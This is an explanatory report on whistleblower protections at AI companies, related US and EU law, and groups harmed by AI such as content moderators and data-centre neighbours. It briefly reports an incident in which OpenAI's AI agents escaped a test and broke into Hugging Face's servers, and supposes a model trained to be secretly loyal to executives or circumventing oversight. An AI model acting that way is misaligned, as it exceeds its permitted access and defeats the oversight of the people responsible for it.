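The windfall clause, the South Korean dividend and Anthropic's fund spread income at most, not control. Altman's compute slices would probably do the same unless people had a secure right to them. The OpenAI Foundation has real control because it can appoint and remove the company's directors, but its board chooses its own members, and in October 2025 nearly the same people sat on both boards. Norway's parliament has a little influence over thousands of companies. Sanders's bill could transfer far more control than any of these if the shares carried votes, but that control would go to whoever ran the fund.

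A government-controlled fund would offer citizens little protection if the government stopped serving people it no longer needed, because it could cut the dividend and keep the voting rights. Shares in each citizen's own name would be harder to take back, but Russians had such shares too, and many sold them when they needed money. A fund could instead hold the shares permanently and let each citizen direct an equal part of its votes. But most people would probably follow someone else's advice on how to vote, perhaps an AI company's.

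## Whistleblowers in AI companies: cases, research and law

Public control of AI companies, whether through shares or laws, depends partly on employees who report what outsiders can't see. Several OpenAI employees have lost their jobs or risked large sums after raising safety concerns, though OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for doing so. Most US whistleblower laws would have protected them only if they had reported illegal conduct. A federal bill to protect employees who warn of dangers even when no law has been broken was introduced in the Senate in May 2025 and was still in committee a year later.

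### Disputes at OpenAI

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, although he stood to lose shares he had already earned, worth nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of public facts.

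After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the clause. The case is unusually clear because the terms were in writing and OpenAI withdrew them. They attached a large financial penalty to criticism, but they do not show that the company punished anyone for a particular warning.

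That June, Kokotajlo and twelve others signed the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because many of the risks were not yet illegal. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. That October, it published its internal policy on raising concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published such a policy in full.

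In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, concede that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

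The largest dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

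The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

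The researchers also wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). That could be true whichever side is right about the dismissals, because employees who don't know which conversations with METR broke the rules are safest saying less.

### What one dismissal can prove

Some dismissals will come soon after a warning by chance, even though the timing looks suspicious. Suppose 400 of an AI company's 4,000 employees raise a safety concern each year, and the company dismisses 3 percent of its staff a year for unrelated reasons. About 12 of the 400 will lose their jobs within a year of speaking up, and about 3 within 90 days, even if nobody retaliates.

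If 30 of the 400 lost their jobs, that would be strong evidence of retaliation, unless they differed from their colleagues in some other way. A court would still need details of each case to tell which of the 30 the company had punished. In the October dispute, the most useful evidence would be the messages to METR, the written policy, and whether other employees shared similar material and kept their jobs.

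News reports are also a poor guide to how often companies retaliate. A manager who listens to a warning and delays a launch rarely makes the news, and neither does an engineer who keeps quiet. The people who signed the two letters chose to speak, so they can't show how common fear is among those who didn't. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff could show how common it is, if a company let independent researchers run one.

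### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Older industries provide better evidence. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. In 82 percent of the cases where the researchers knew the employee's name, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities.

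These figures cover only discovered frauds, but employees found more of them than the professionals whose job was to look, and AI companies have fewer outside inspectors than banks do. The main difference is that an accountant who reports fraud can point to false invoices, while an AI researcher may be warning about something that has not happened yet, which officials will find harder to check.

### Whether rewards help

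Dyck and colleagues also found that employees uncovered 41 percent of frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Health companies often defraud the government, and the US False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of any money the government recovers from such frauds.

More reports are useful only if enough of them are accurate. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied the effect of reward size in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), using court rulings that made rewards under the same Act more or less generous in different parts of the country. Where rewards became more generous, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and a larger share of them settled, which suggests the additional reports were not mostly frivolous.

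Rewards attract some useless tips. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the approximately 25,000 tips the SEC received in its 2024 financial year. But the SEC's reward scheme has also produced many useful tips. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers, an average of about $5 million each.

The SEC's whistleblower reward scheme would be hard to copy for AI safety because it pays whistleblowers a percentage of the fines the SEC collects, and a company that has broken no law pays no fine. A $5 million reward might also be too small to persuade someone at Anthropic to come forward, since the average employee's shares were worth several times as much when the company listed. Rewards seem more promising for reports of ordinary lawbreaking, such as deceiving investors, than for warnings about a dangerous model.

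### How often retaliation complaints succeed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6 percent of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided in the first three years, and 6.5 percent of those that went on to an administrative judge.

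Some of the losing complaints were presumably weak, and the figures don't count settlements as wins. But many failed on technicalities. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites two senators who complained that the department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that employees don't have to prove their employer intended to retaliate.

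The early results are a warning for the proposed AI bill, which would send complaints to the same department under the same procedure. If most complainants lose before a judge hears the facts, a generous remedy will help few of them.

### One warning under several laws

Suppose an engineer discovers that a new model will help users attack the software in hospital infusion pumps. An attack could kill 20 people and cause $50 million in damage. No statute forbids releasing the model, and the company has said nothing false about it. The engineer tells a manager, who does nothing. The engineer then tells a government agency, and the company fires the engineer.

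The table compares two state laws, the EU's directive and the proposed federal bill.

| | California's SB 53 | New York Labor Law, section 740 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose job involves serious safety risks | Employees and independent contractors, including former ones | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others | Employees and independent contractors, including former ones |
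| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of any law, and substantial dangers to public health or safety | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, poor responses to substantial dangers, and security gaps that could allow theft of advanced AI |
| To whom | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Supervisors, public bodies | Company channels, authorities and sometimes the public | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
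| Burden of proof | Employee shows the report contributed to the punishment, then the company must prove it would have acted anyway | Employee shows the company acted because of the report | Company must prove it had another reason | Same as SB 53 |
| Remedies | Temporary court orders, legal fees | Job back, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | Compensation and temporary protection under national law | Job back, double back pay, damages, legal fees |
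| Anonymity | Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel | No special rule | Each country decides whether to accept anonymous reports | No special rule |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, would probably not help the engineer. It protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks, and it counts a risk as catastrophic only above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The engineer might still have a case under California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, so if the company had promised to fix this kind of danger before release, ignoring it would be a violation. If a company punishes the employee within 90 days of the report, California presumes retaliation unless the company can show otherwise.

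New York law would protect the engineer if they worked there, because section 740 covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. Employees usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor first, which the engineer did. Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among mostly patchy state laws, but many of the leading AI companies have their main offices in California.

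In Europe the answer depends on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The engineer could reasonably report a breach if the company ignored such a risk, but the directive would not protect a report about danger that remained after the company had done everything the Act requires. The directive has protected reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

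The EU AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports, and officials can ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity. An engineer in San Francisco could use it too, but the ban on retaliation comes from the national laws of EU countries and probably would not stop a Californian employer from dismissing the engineer.

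The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that Congress has protected them industry by industry. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies with AI products if they report wrongdoing such as securities fraud. Anthropic's employees therefore gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. It would help an engineer who reported a danger only if the company had misled its shareholders about that danger.

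Laws for employees of federal contractors go further and cover substantial dangers to public health or safety. Many AI companies sell to the government, so the engineer might qualify. A court would have to decide whether the protection extends to a danger unrelated to the government contract.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would probably protect the engineer, because it covers anyone who reasonably believes that a company has failed to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. If the Labor Department did not decide the case within 180 days, the engineer could take it to federal court and ask for a jury.

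The word "appropriately" could let the company add a filter that users can easily get around, and then argue that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase so that whistleblowers need to show only the danger. They expect courts would otherwise need years to settle what it means. Their criticism is convincing because engineers have to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled.

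*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the committee responsible for it. The bill had not received a vote as of June 2026, when Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) still listed its referral to that committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action.

That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. But the Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of other amendments to the same bill, all "ordered to lie on the table", which means they have no effect unless the Senate takes them up. In August the amendment's supporters were still urging Congress to act.

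The third proposal is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and whistleblower protection is a small part of it. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill stronger. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. A bill that covers many subjects gives more people a reason to oppose it, even if few of them object to protecting whistleblowers.

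*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would create a confidential federal channel through which developers and members of the public could report critical safety incidents. The official in charge would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review reports from the public. An engineer at an AI company might be able to use the channel, but a danger that has not yet caused harm may not count as an incident.

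The draft would also help whistleblowers by forbidding developers to make knowingly false statements about catastrophic risks in their published reports. Bullock and Arnold describe a company that finds its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, releases it with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results. They think it is highly uncertain whether this breaks any existing law. Under the draft, the false report could be a violation, so an employee who exposed it would not need a law that protects warnings about dangers that break no law.

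### Trade secrets, security and mistaken reports

Companies have good reasons to limit what employees disclose. A competitor could save a lot of money by learning how a rival trains its models. A report on the infusion pumps might contain instructions for attacking them, and hackers could steal it from a government office that stored it carelessly. If employees could freely send test results to any outside group, managers might show those results to fewer people, so fewer would be able to spot a danger.

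Grassley's bill deals with much of this by limiting who may receive a report. Bullock and Arnold note that it doesn't protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and probably doesn't protect reports of highly speculative harms. They also argue that the bill places little burden on companies, because it sets no safety rules and only bars them from retaliating. Even some commentators who generally oppose regulation have welcomed AI whistleblower bills.

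Because of its limit on recipients, the bill probably would not have protected messages to METR like those in the October dispute, since METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill also doesn't cover people who work for such evaluators, because the AI company doesn't employ them. They propose covering anyone given access to a company's non-public AI system under a written agreement with the company. That would protect some of the people most likely to notice misleading test results, and the agreement could still require them to keep trade secrets from competitors.

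Trade-secret law leaves another gap. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people give secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and the engineer in the example doesn't suspect one. Grassley's bill protects "any lawful act" of providing information, so a company could argue that handing over secret documents was unlawful. Congress could prevent that argument by extending the trade-secret exception to reports of serious danger.

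Some reports will be wrong, but the laws in the table generally protect people who had reasonable grounds for them, because employees would otherwise have to investigate their employer before telling anyone. Officials can check a confidential report without publishing it, so an honest mistake does limited damage. A false public accusation can hurt a company before anyone checks it, which is a reason to require whistleblowers to try official channels first.

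Gitau and colleagues accept that order but want to protect whistleblowers who go public when those channels have failed or would be useless, or when the danger is imminent and serious, except where the information is classified. EU law already protects public disclosure under broadly similar conditions. Without any such protection, employees whose reports officials ignore must either stay silent or go public and lose their legal defence.

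### Pressure through shares, visas and contracts

Under Grassley's bill, a dismissed employee who won their case would receive twice their back pay. It is unclear whether back pay includes unvested shares, which a company has promised but the employee receives only by staying. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in shares.

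Suppose half of an employee's pay is in shares, and a court awards twice the lost salary but nothing for the shares. If the share price stays the same, the award equals the salary and shares the employee lost during the case. If the price triples, the award covers half the loss. Gitau and colleagues warn of remedies that cover only 20 to 30 percent of the harm. In this example, the price would have to rise roughly six- to ninefold for the award to cover so little, although an employee who also lost later share grants would be worse off. AI companies' shares have risen very fast, so employees have good reason to want the law to mention shares explicitly.

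Retaliation is a more urgent worry for a foreign engineer on an H-1B work visa, who usually has no more than 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. The Labor Department can take 180 days before the engineer may go to court. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work while their complaint is pending. They also propose letting courts keep any whistleblower in the job during the case if there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. The second proposal would help many employees who don't depend on a visa, but it could be difficult for a company that believes the employee leaked its secrets.

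Contracts can silence people even when no court would enforce them. Grassley's bill would stop companies from using a contract to take away an employee's right to report, but an employee who doesn't know this may keep quiet anyway. A stricter SEC rule forbids companies to impede reports to the agency in any way, including through confidentiality agreements. SB 53 similarly bars AI developers from adopting policies or contracts that prevent the reports it protects. Such a rule works before anyone has to risk a lawsuit, so it would probably have done more about OpenAI's 2024 exit terms than a right to compensation afterwards.

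Some of the proposed penalties look excessive. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $680 million for mistreating one employee. Fines that large would deter retaliation, but they might also make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever filed a report. The 90-day presumption, which Gitau and colleagues would copy from California, creates a milder version of this problem, because someone who expects to lose their job could file a report first. But a company could rebut the presumption if it had good records of the employee's poor performance.

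### Reports about the misuse of power

Most of these laws are about accidents, crimes and dangers to health. Someone trying to gain unchecked power with AI might cause none of these at first. The most valuable reports about power concentration would concern things that people outside a company can't see:

- executives who train a model to be secretly loyal to them before selling it to an army
- a chief executive who uses a powerful unreleased model to outmanoeuvre the board
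- an official who asks a company to remove its limits on domestic surveillance and to keep the request quiet
- rival developers who secretly agree not to compete

Grassley's bill would probably protect a report about the hidden loyalty, because a model that obeyed a few executives instead of the army's commanders would endanger national security. It would less clearly protect a report about the chief executive's private use of a model, which might break no federal law and pose no specific danger to public safety. The draft Great American AI Act would make large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A model that obediently helps its owner gain control of the company may not count as such a risk.

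An employee gains little by reporting an official's abuse of power to the department that official runs. Grassley's bill would protect employees who report to any member of Congress, including members of the opposition. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' employees from retaliation ordered by a federal official, according to Congress.wiki (2026). That would matter at an AI company that depends on defence contracts, because an official could threaten those contracts unless the company dismissed the whistleblower.

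In October, three members of the House introduced a bill that would protect and offer incentives to people who report violations of competition and consumer law, such as a secret agreement between rivals, to the Federal Trade Commission (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). Rewards could work well here, since officials can fine companies that break these laws.

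Congress could narrow the remaining gap by adding abuse of authority to what AI employees may report. Contractors' employees can already report it when it concerns a government contract. For private companies, the law would need a narrow definition, such as deceiving the board about what a model can do or who controls it, to exclude ordinary quarrels between executives.

Whistleblowing also requires a witness. Training a secretly loyal model today would probably involve several engineers, any of whom could report it. If AI systems did most of that work, an executive might need to tell only one or two people, or nobody.

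## Groups and countries most exposed: field studies and protections

Unlike an engineer who reports a dangerous model, most people whom AI may harm work outside AI companies and hear about the companies' decisions late, if at all. By late 2026 researchers had documented harm to content moderators, to families whom a government wrongly suspected of fraud and, less conclusively, to people living near data centres. The danger to office clerks and to countries without AI companies was still mostly a forecast.

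How vulnerable people are depends on how much harm they are likely to suffer, how well they can adapt, and whether they have the power to object. A software developer in Seattle and a payroll clerk in a small town may be equally exposed to AI, but the developer has savings and many other employers nearby. Tenants living near a new data centre may be unable to hire a lawyer or move away, as a rich family there could.

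### Office workers with little room to adapt

Most US workers in jobs highly exposed to AI seem fairly well placed to find other work. In a study for the Brookings Institution, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) scored 356 occupations on four things that help people after they lose a job: savings, skills that growing occupations also need, a densely populated area, and youth. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median scores.

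Another 6.1 million had scores in the bottom quarter, and about 86 percent of them are women. Nearly all of this group are office clerks, secretaries, receptionists and medical secretaries. These workers are an unusually large share of the workforce in college towns and small state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where a laid-off secretary has fewer employers to try.

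The pattern is more reliable than the estimated number of workers. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), a book chapter based on the same research, covers 300 occupations and gives a total of only 3.3 million such workers, while the introduction to the same book gives 7.2 million. The scores also describe occupations rather than people, so a 30-year-old secretary with rich parents gets the same score as a 60-year-old secretary with debts.

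Manning and colleagues warn that the evidence behind the scores comes mostly from local layoffs. A receptionist laid off by one insurer may find work at a nearby clinic, but being good at the job and living in a big city won't help much if AI answers the phone everywhere. The scores are therefore most useful for the early stages of automation.

A March 2026 brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, found that women are also more exposed to AI than men in 88 percent of the countries it analysed, according to Manila Bulletin (2026). In some of these countries, including the Philippines, more than 40 percent of women's employment is exposed. The ILO also reports that 29 percent of female-dominated occupations are exposed, compared with 16 percent of male-dominated ones. In the most exposed categories, the shares are 16 percent of female-dominated occupations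 and 3 percent of male-dominated ones. These occupation figures don't show what share of women will lose their jobs.

Manning and colleagues suggest using scores like theirs to decide who should get help first. Wage insurance looks promising for older clerks, because the US scheme got workers over 50 back into jobs sooner, but nobody has tested it on people who lost work to AI. It also doesn't change how employers introduce AI. Hollywood writers influenced that in 2023, when a five-month strike won them a contract limiting how studios may use AI. Few clerks could do the same, since only about 6 percent of US private-sector workers belong to a union.

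### People who label data and moderate content

AI companies need people to label the examples that models learn from, and social networks need people to remove violent material. Much of this work goes to outsourcing firms in poorer countries, and these firms often keep their contracts secret.

Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, found that some moderators could use European data-protection law to obtain their employment terms. The law lets people request the personal data that a company holds about them, and it can apply to workers in Africa if their employer moves data into or out of Europe. Five former workers in Kenya and Nigeria sent requests to the outsourcing firms Sama and Teleperformance, and four received contracts or letters setting out their terms.

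Teleperformance paid two of the workers 30,000 and 36,000 Kenyan shillings a month for 45 to 48 hours a week. The lower salary is about $230, or a little over $1 an hour. Sama paid 60,000 shillings, including an allowance. One Teleperformance worker had the title "Swahili customer service representative" and had expected only to translate, but the job included moderating potentially traumatic material. Sama's confidentiality agreements lasted five years after the job ended and covered almost any information about the company's operations, which could include the workers' own hours and tasks.

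Five people are too few to represent the industry, and five of the paper's seven authors belong to a moderators' union. But the documents came from the companies, so they are good evidence of what these workers had signed.

Psychological harm is harder to measure. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. About 26 percent scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and almost half scored above the threshold for depression.

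Questionnaires like these may overstate how many people are ill. Gauthier and colleagues also compared 19 moderators near Seattle with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD threshold on the questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed the disorder in only one. The interviewers still rated PTSD symptoms as much more severe among the moderators than in the other group, and found current mood disorders about eight times as often among them. That ratio is imprecise because the groups were small, but they were similar in age, income and hours worked.

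The hours moderators spent on distressing material did not significantly predict their symptoms in the international survey. Depression was worse among those who thought their employer cared little about their wellbeing. This suggests that better management could help, but depressed people may also judge their employers more harshly, and the study didn't test any change in working conditions.

Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook content for Sama in Kenya, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022, according to Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*. About 185 other moderators brought a second case after losing their jobs. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) lists human trafficking and unfair dismissal among the accusations. A medical expert examined 140 of the moderators, and the court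 filings describe PTSD and major depression, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. These diagnoses can support individual claims, but they don't show how common the illnesses are among moderators, because people who sue are not a random sample.

Meta replied that it couldn't be sued in Kenya because it was not based there, but it lost that argument on appeal in September 2024, AP reported. Meta has also said that it requires contractors to provide counselling and to pay more than is usual in the industry. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its rulings in both cases, leaving the companies' liability undecided. Motaung had by then waited nearly four years. In August another 30 former moderators sued for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

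US moderators received compensation sooner. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim on behalf of about 11,250 of them, an average of roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. It also promised tools that mute videos and better access to counselling.

The Kenyan government has reasons not to press Meta. Atieno and colleagues report that Sama took the dispute to Kenya's president, and *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that the government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. Those jobs can disappear quickly, as in April 2026, when Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). A country that imposes strict rules when its neighbours do not risks losing such contracts to them.

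Three protections have had some effect or may soon:

- Public ratings can improve conditions for a while. Fairwork, a research project that scores employers, found that Sama initially met none of its standards. Sama changed 24 policies and reached 5 out of 10 in 2023, but had fallen back to 3 by the next evaluation.
- Data requests gave four workers their contracts, though it took months and repeated letters, and the fifth got none.
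- A Kenyan court ruled in 2026 that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements, as Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, report.

Only the last could give moderators a regular say in quotas and rest breaks. It would work better if the agreement also bound Meta or whichever company sets the contractor's targets. Campaigners who called for compensation in November also wanted tighter regulation of the outsourcing industry (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

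### Neighbours of data centres

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in south-west Memphis, Tennessee, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a lot of industrial pollution. The grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, counted up to 35 of them in 2025. None had an air-pollution permit. xAI and local officials said temporary turbines didn't need one for the first year. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15.

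The evidence on air quality conflicts. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they left out ozone. An analysis by University of Tennessee researchers, published in Time magazine, found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels next to the site had risen by 79 percent. Peaks depend heavily on the weather, and neither study measured anyone's health. If xAI had applied for a permit before running the turbines, it would have had to estimate their emissions, and residents could have challenged the estimates. The county did not hold its public hearing until April 2025, when many turbines had been running for months.

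The project also brings Memphis and its county millions of dollars a year in property tax from xAI, and the city council voted to spend a quarter of the city's share on neighbourhoods within five miles of the site.

Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and they have brought it construction jobs and tax revenue. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission, credits the industry with 74,000 jobs, mostly in construction. A typical building employs about 50 people once it is running, including contractors. The tax revenue lasts longer than the construction jobs. In Loudoun County, data centres provided 31 percent of local government revenue, which pays for schools and keeps other taxes down.

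Residents may also pay for data centres through their electricity bills. In PJM, the power market that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, its independent monitor calculated that data-centre demand added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving power stations for the year from June 2025. That is about $139 per person, although businesses pay part of it. The Virginia commission found that data centres had so far paid their fair share, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

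In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, Wiser and colleagues (2025) found that between 2019 and 2024 prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew more. A new customer can help pay for existing power lines, but once the spare capacity is gone, the utility has to build more, and everyone's bill may rise.

A separate tariff for data centres can protect households from much of the cost of new power lines reserved for projects that are later cancelled. Since July 2025, the utility AEP Ohio has made large new data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. After the rule took effect, requests for connections fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of the earlier requests were speculative. The tariff doesn't reduce noise or pollution.

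Neighbours can ask for more in a community benefit agreement, a contract in which a developer promises benefits such as local jobs or quieter equipment in return for local support. The best-known precedent is a 2001 agreement on a sports and entertainment district in Los Angeles, which included parks, affordable housing and goals for local hiring. There is little evidence yet on how well such agreements work for data centres. Residents have the most bargaining power when they can still block the project, as voters did in nearly all the ballot measures of November 2026, but a town that blocks a data centre also gives up the tax revenue.

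### People judged by automated systems

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications that might contain errors or fraud. Applicants without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that officials then checked the high-scoring applications by hand without knowing why the algorithm had flagged them. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros because of small mistakes, such as a missing signature.

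The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The algorithm was only one cause of the scandal, since false accusations had begun before 2013 and officials interpreted the law as requiring full repayment even for minor errors. But the algorithm made that harsh policy fall disproportionately on people with foreign nationality, who often had the least money to challenge it.

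The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000. Some parents waited years for a full settlement, and money could not restore a lost home or marriage. The parents could not get the information they needed to defend themselves, so it took a lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament to expose what had happened.

Having an official check the algorithm's choices had not protected the parents. Sania and colleagues call a check without real enforcement a "symbolic safeguard". Amsterdam gave affected people more of a say by consulting a council of welfare recipients and their advocates about a welfare algorithm that it later abandoned. The council opposed the system but could only advise, and the city ran its pilot anyway.

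Employers use similar tools to sort job applications. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Résumé Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, gave three AI models CVs that were identical except for the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests, and names associated with women in only 11 percent. The models were not commercial hiring products, so the results show that the bias can occur but not how common it is in the tools employers use.

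A person who makes the final decision may not correct an AI system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates using simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them about 90 percent of the time.

AI can also treat applicants better than people do. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, mainly in the Philippines, to an interview with a human or an AI. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers and were more likely to still be in the job a month later. Of those who could choose their interviewer, 78 percent preferred the AI. Since human recruiters also discriminate, a useful law would require employers to test their whole hiring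 process for it, with and without the software.

Legislators have repeatedly delayed the main laws on such systems. The EU's AI Act classes hiring and welfare decisions as high-risk, so developers must test their systems for bias and design them to allow human oversight. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, delayed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions and letting them correct their data and ask for human review.

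New York City's experience suggests that transparency rules need enforcement. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an audit for racial and gender bias. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers can decide whether the law covers their tool, so nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking it.

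### Countries without AI companies

Poor countries can grow faster than rich ones because they don't have to invent everything themselves. A garment factory in Bangladesh can import the same sewing machines as one in Italy and pay much lower wages, which attracts investors and gradually raises local incomes. Trammell argues that full automation would end this catch-up growth. If robots could sew shirts anywhere, low wages would no longer attract investors, and each country's income would depend on how much capital it already had.

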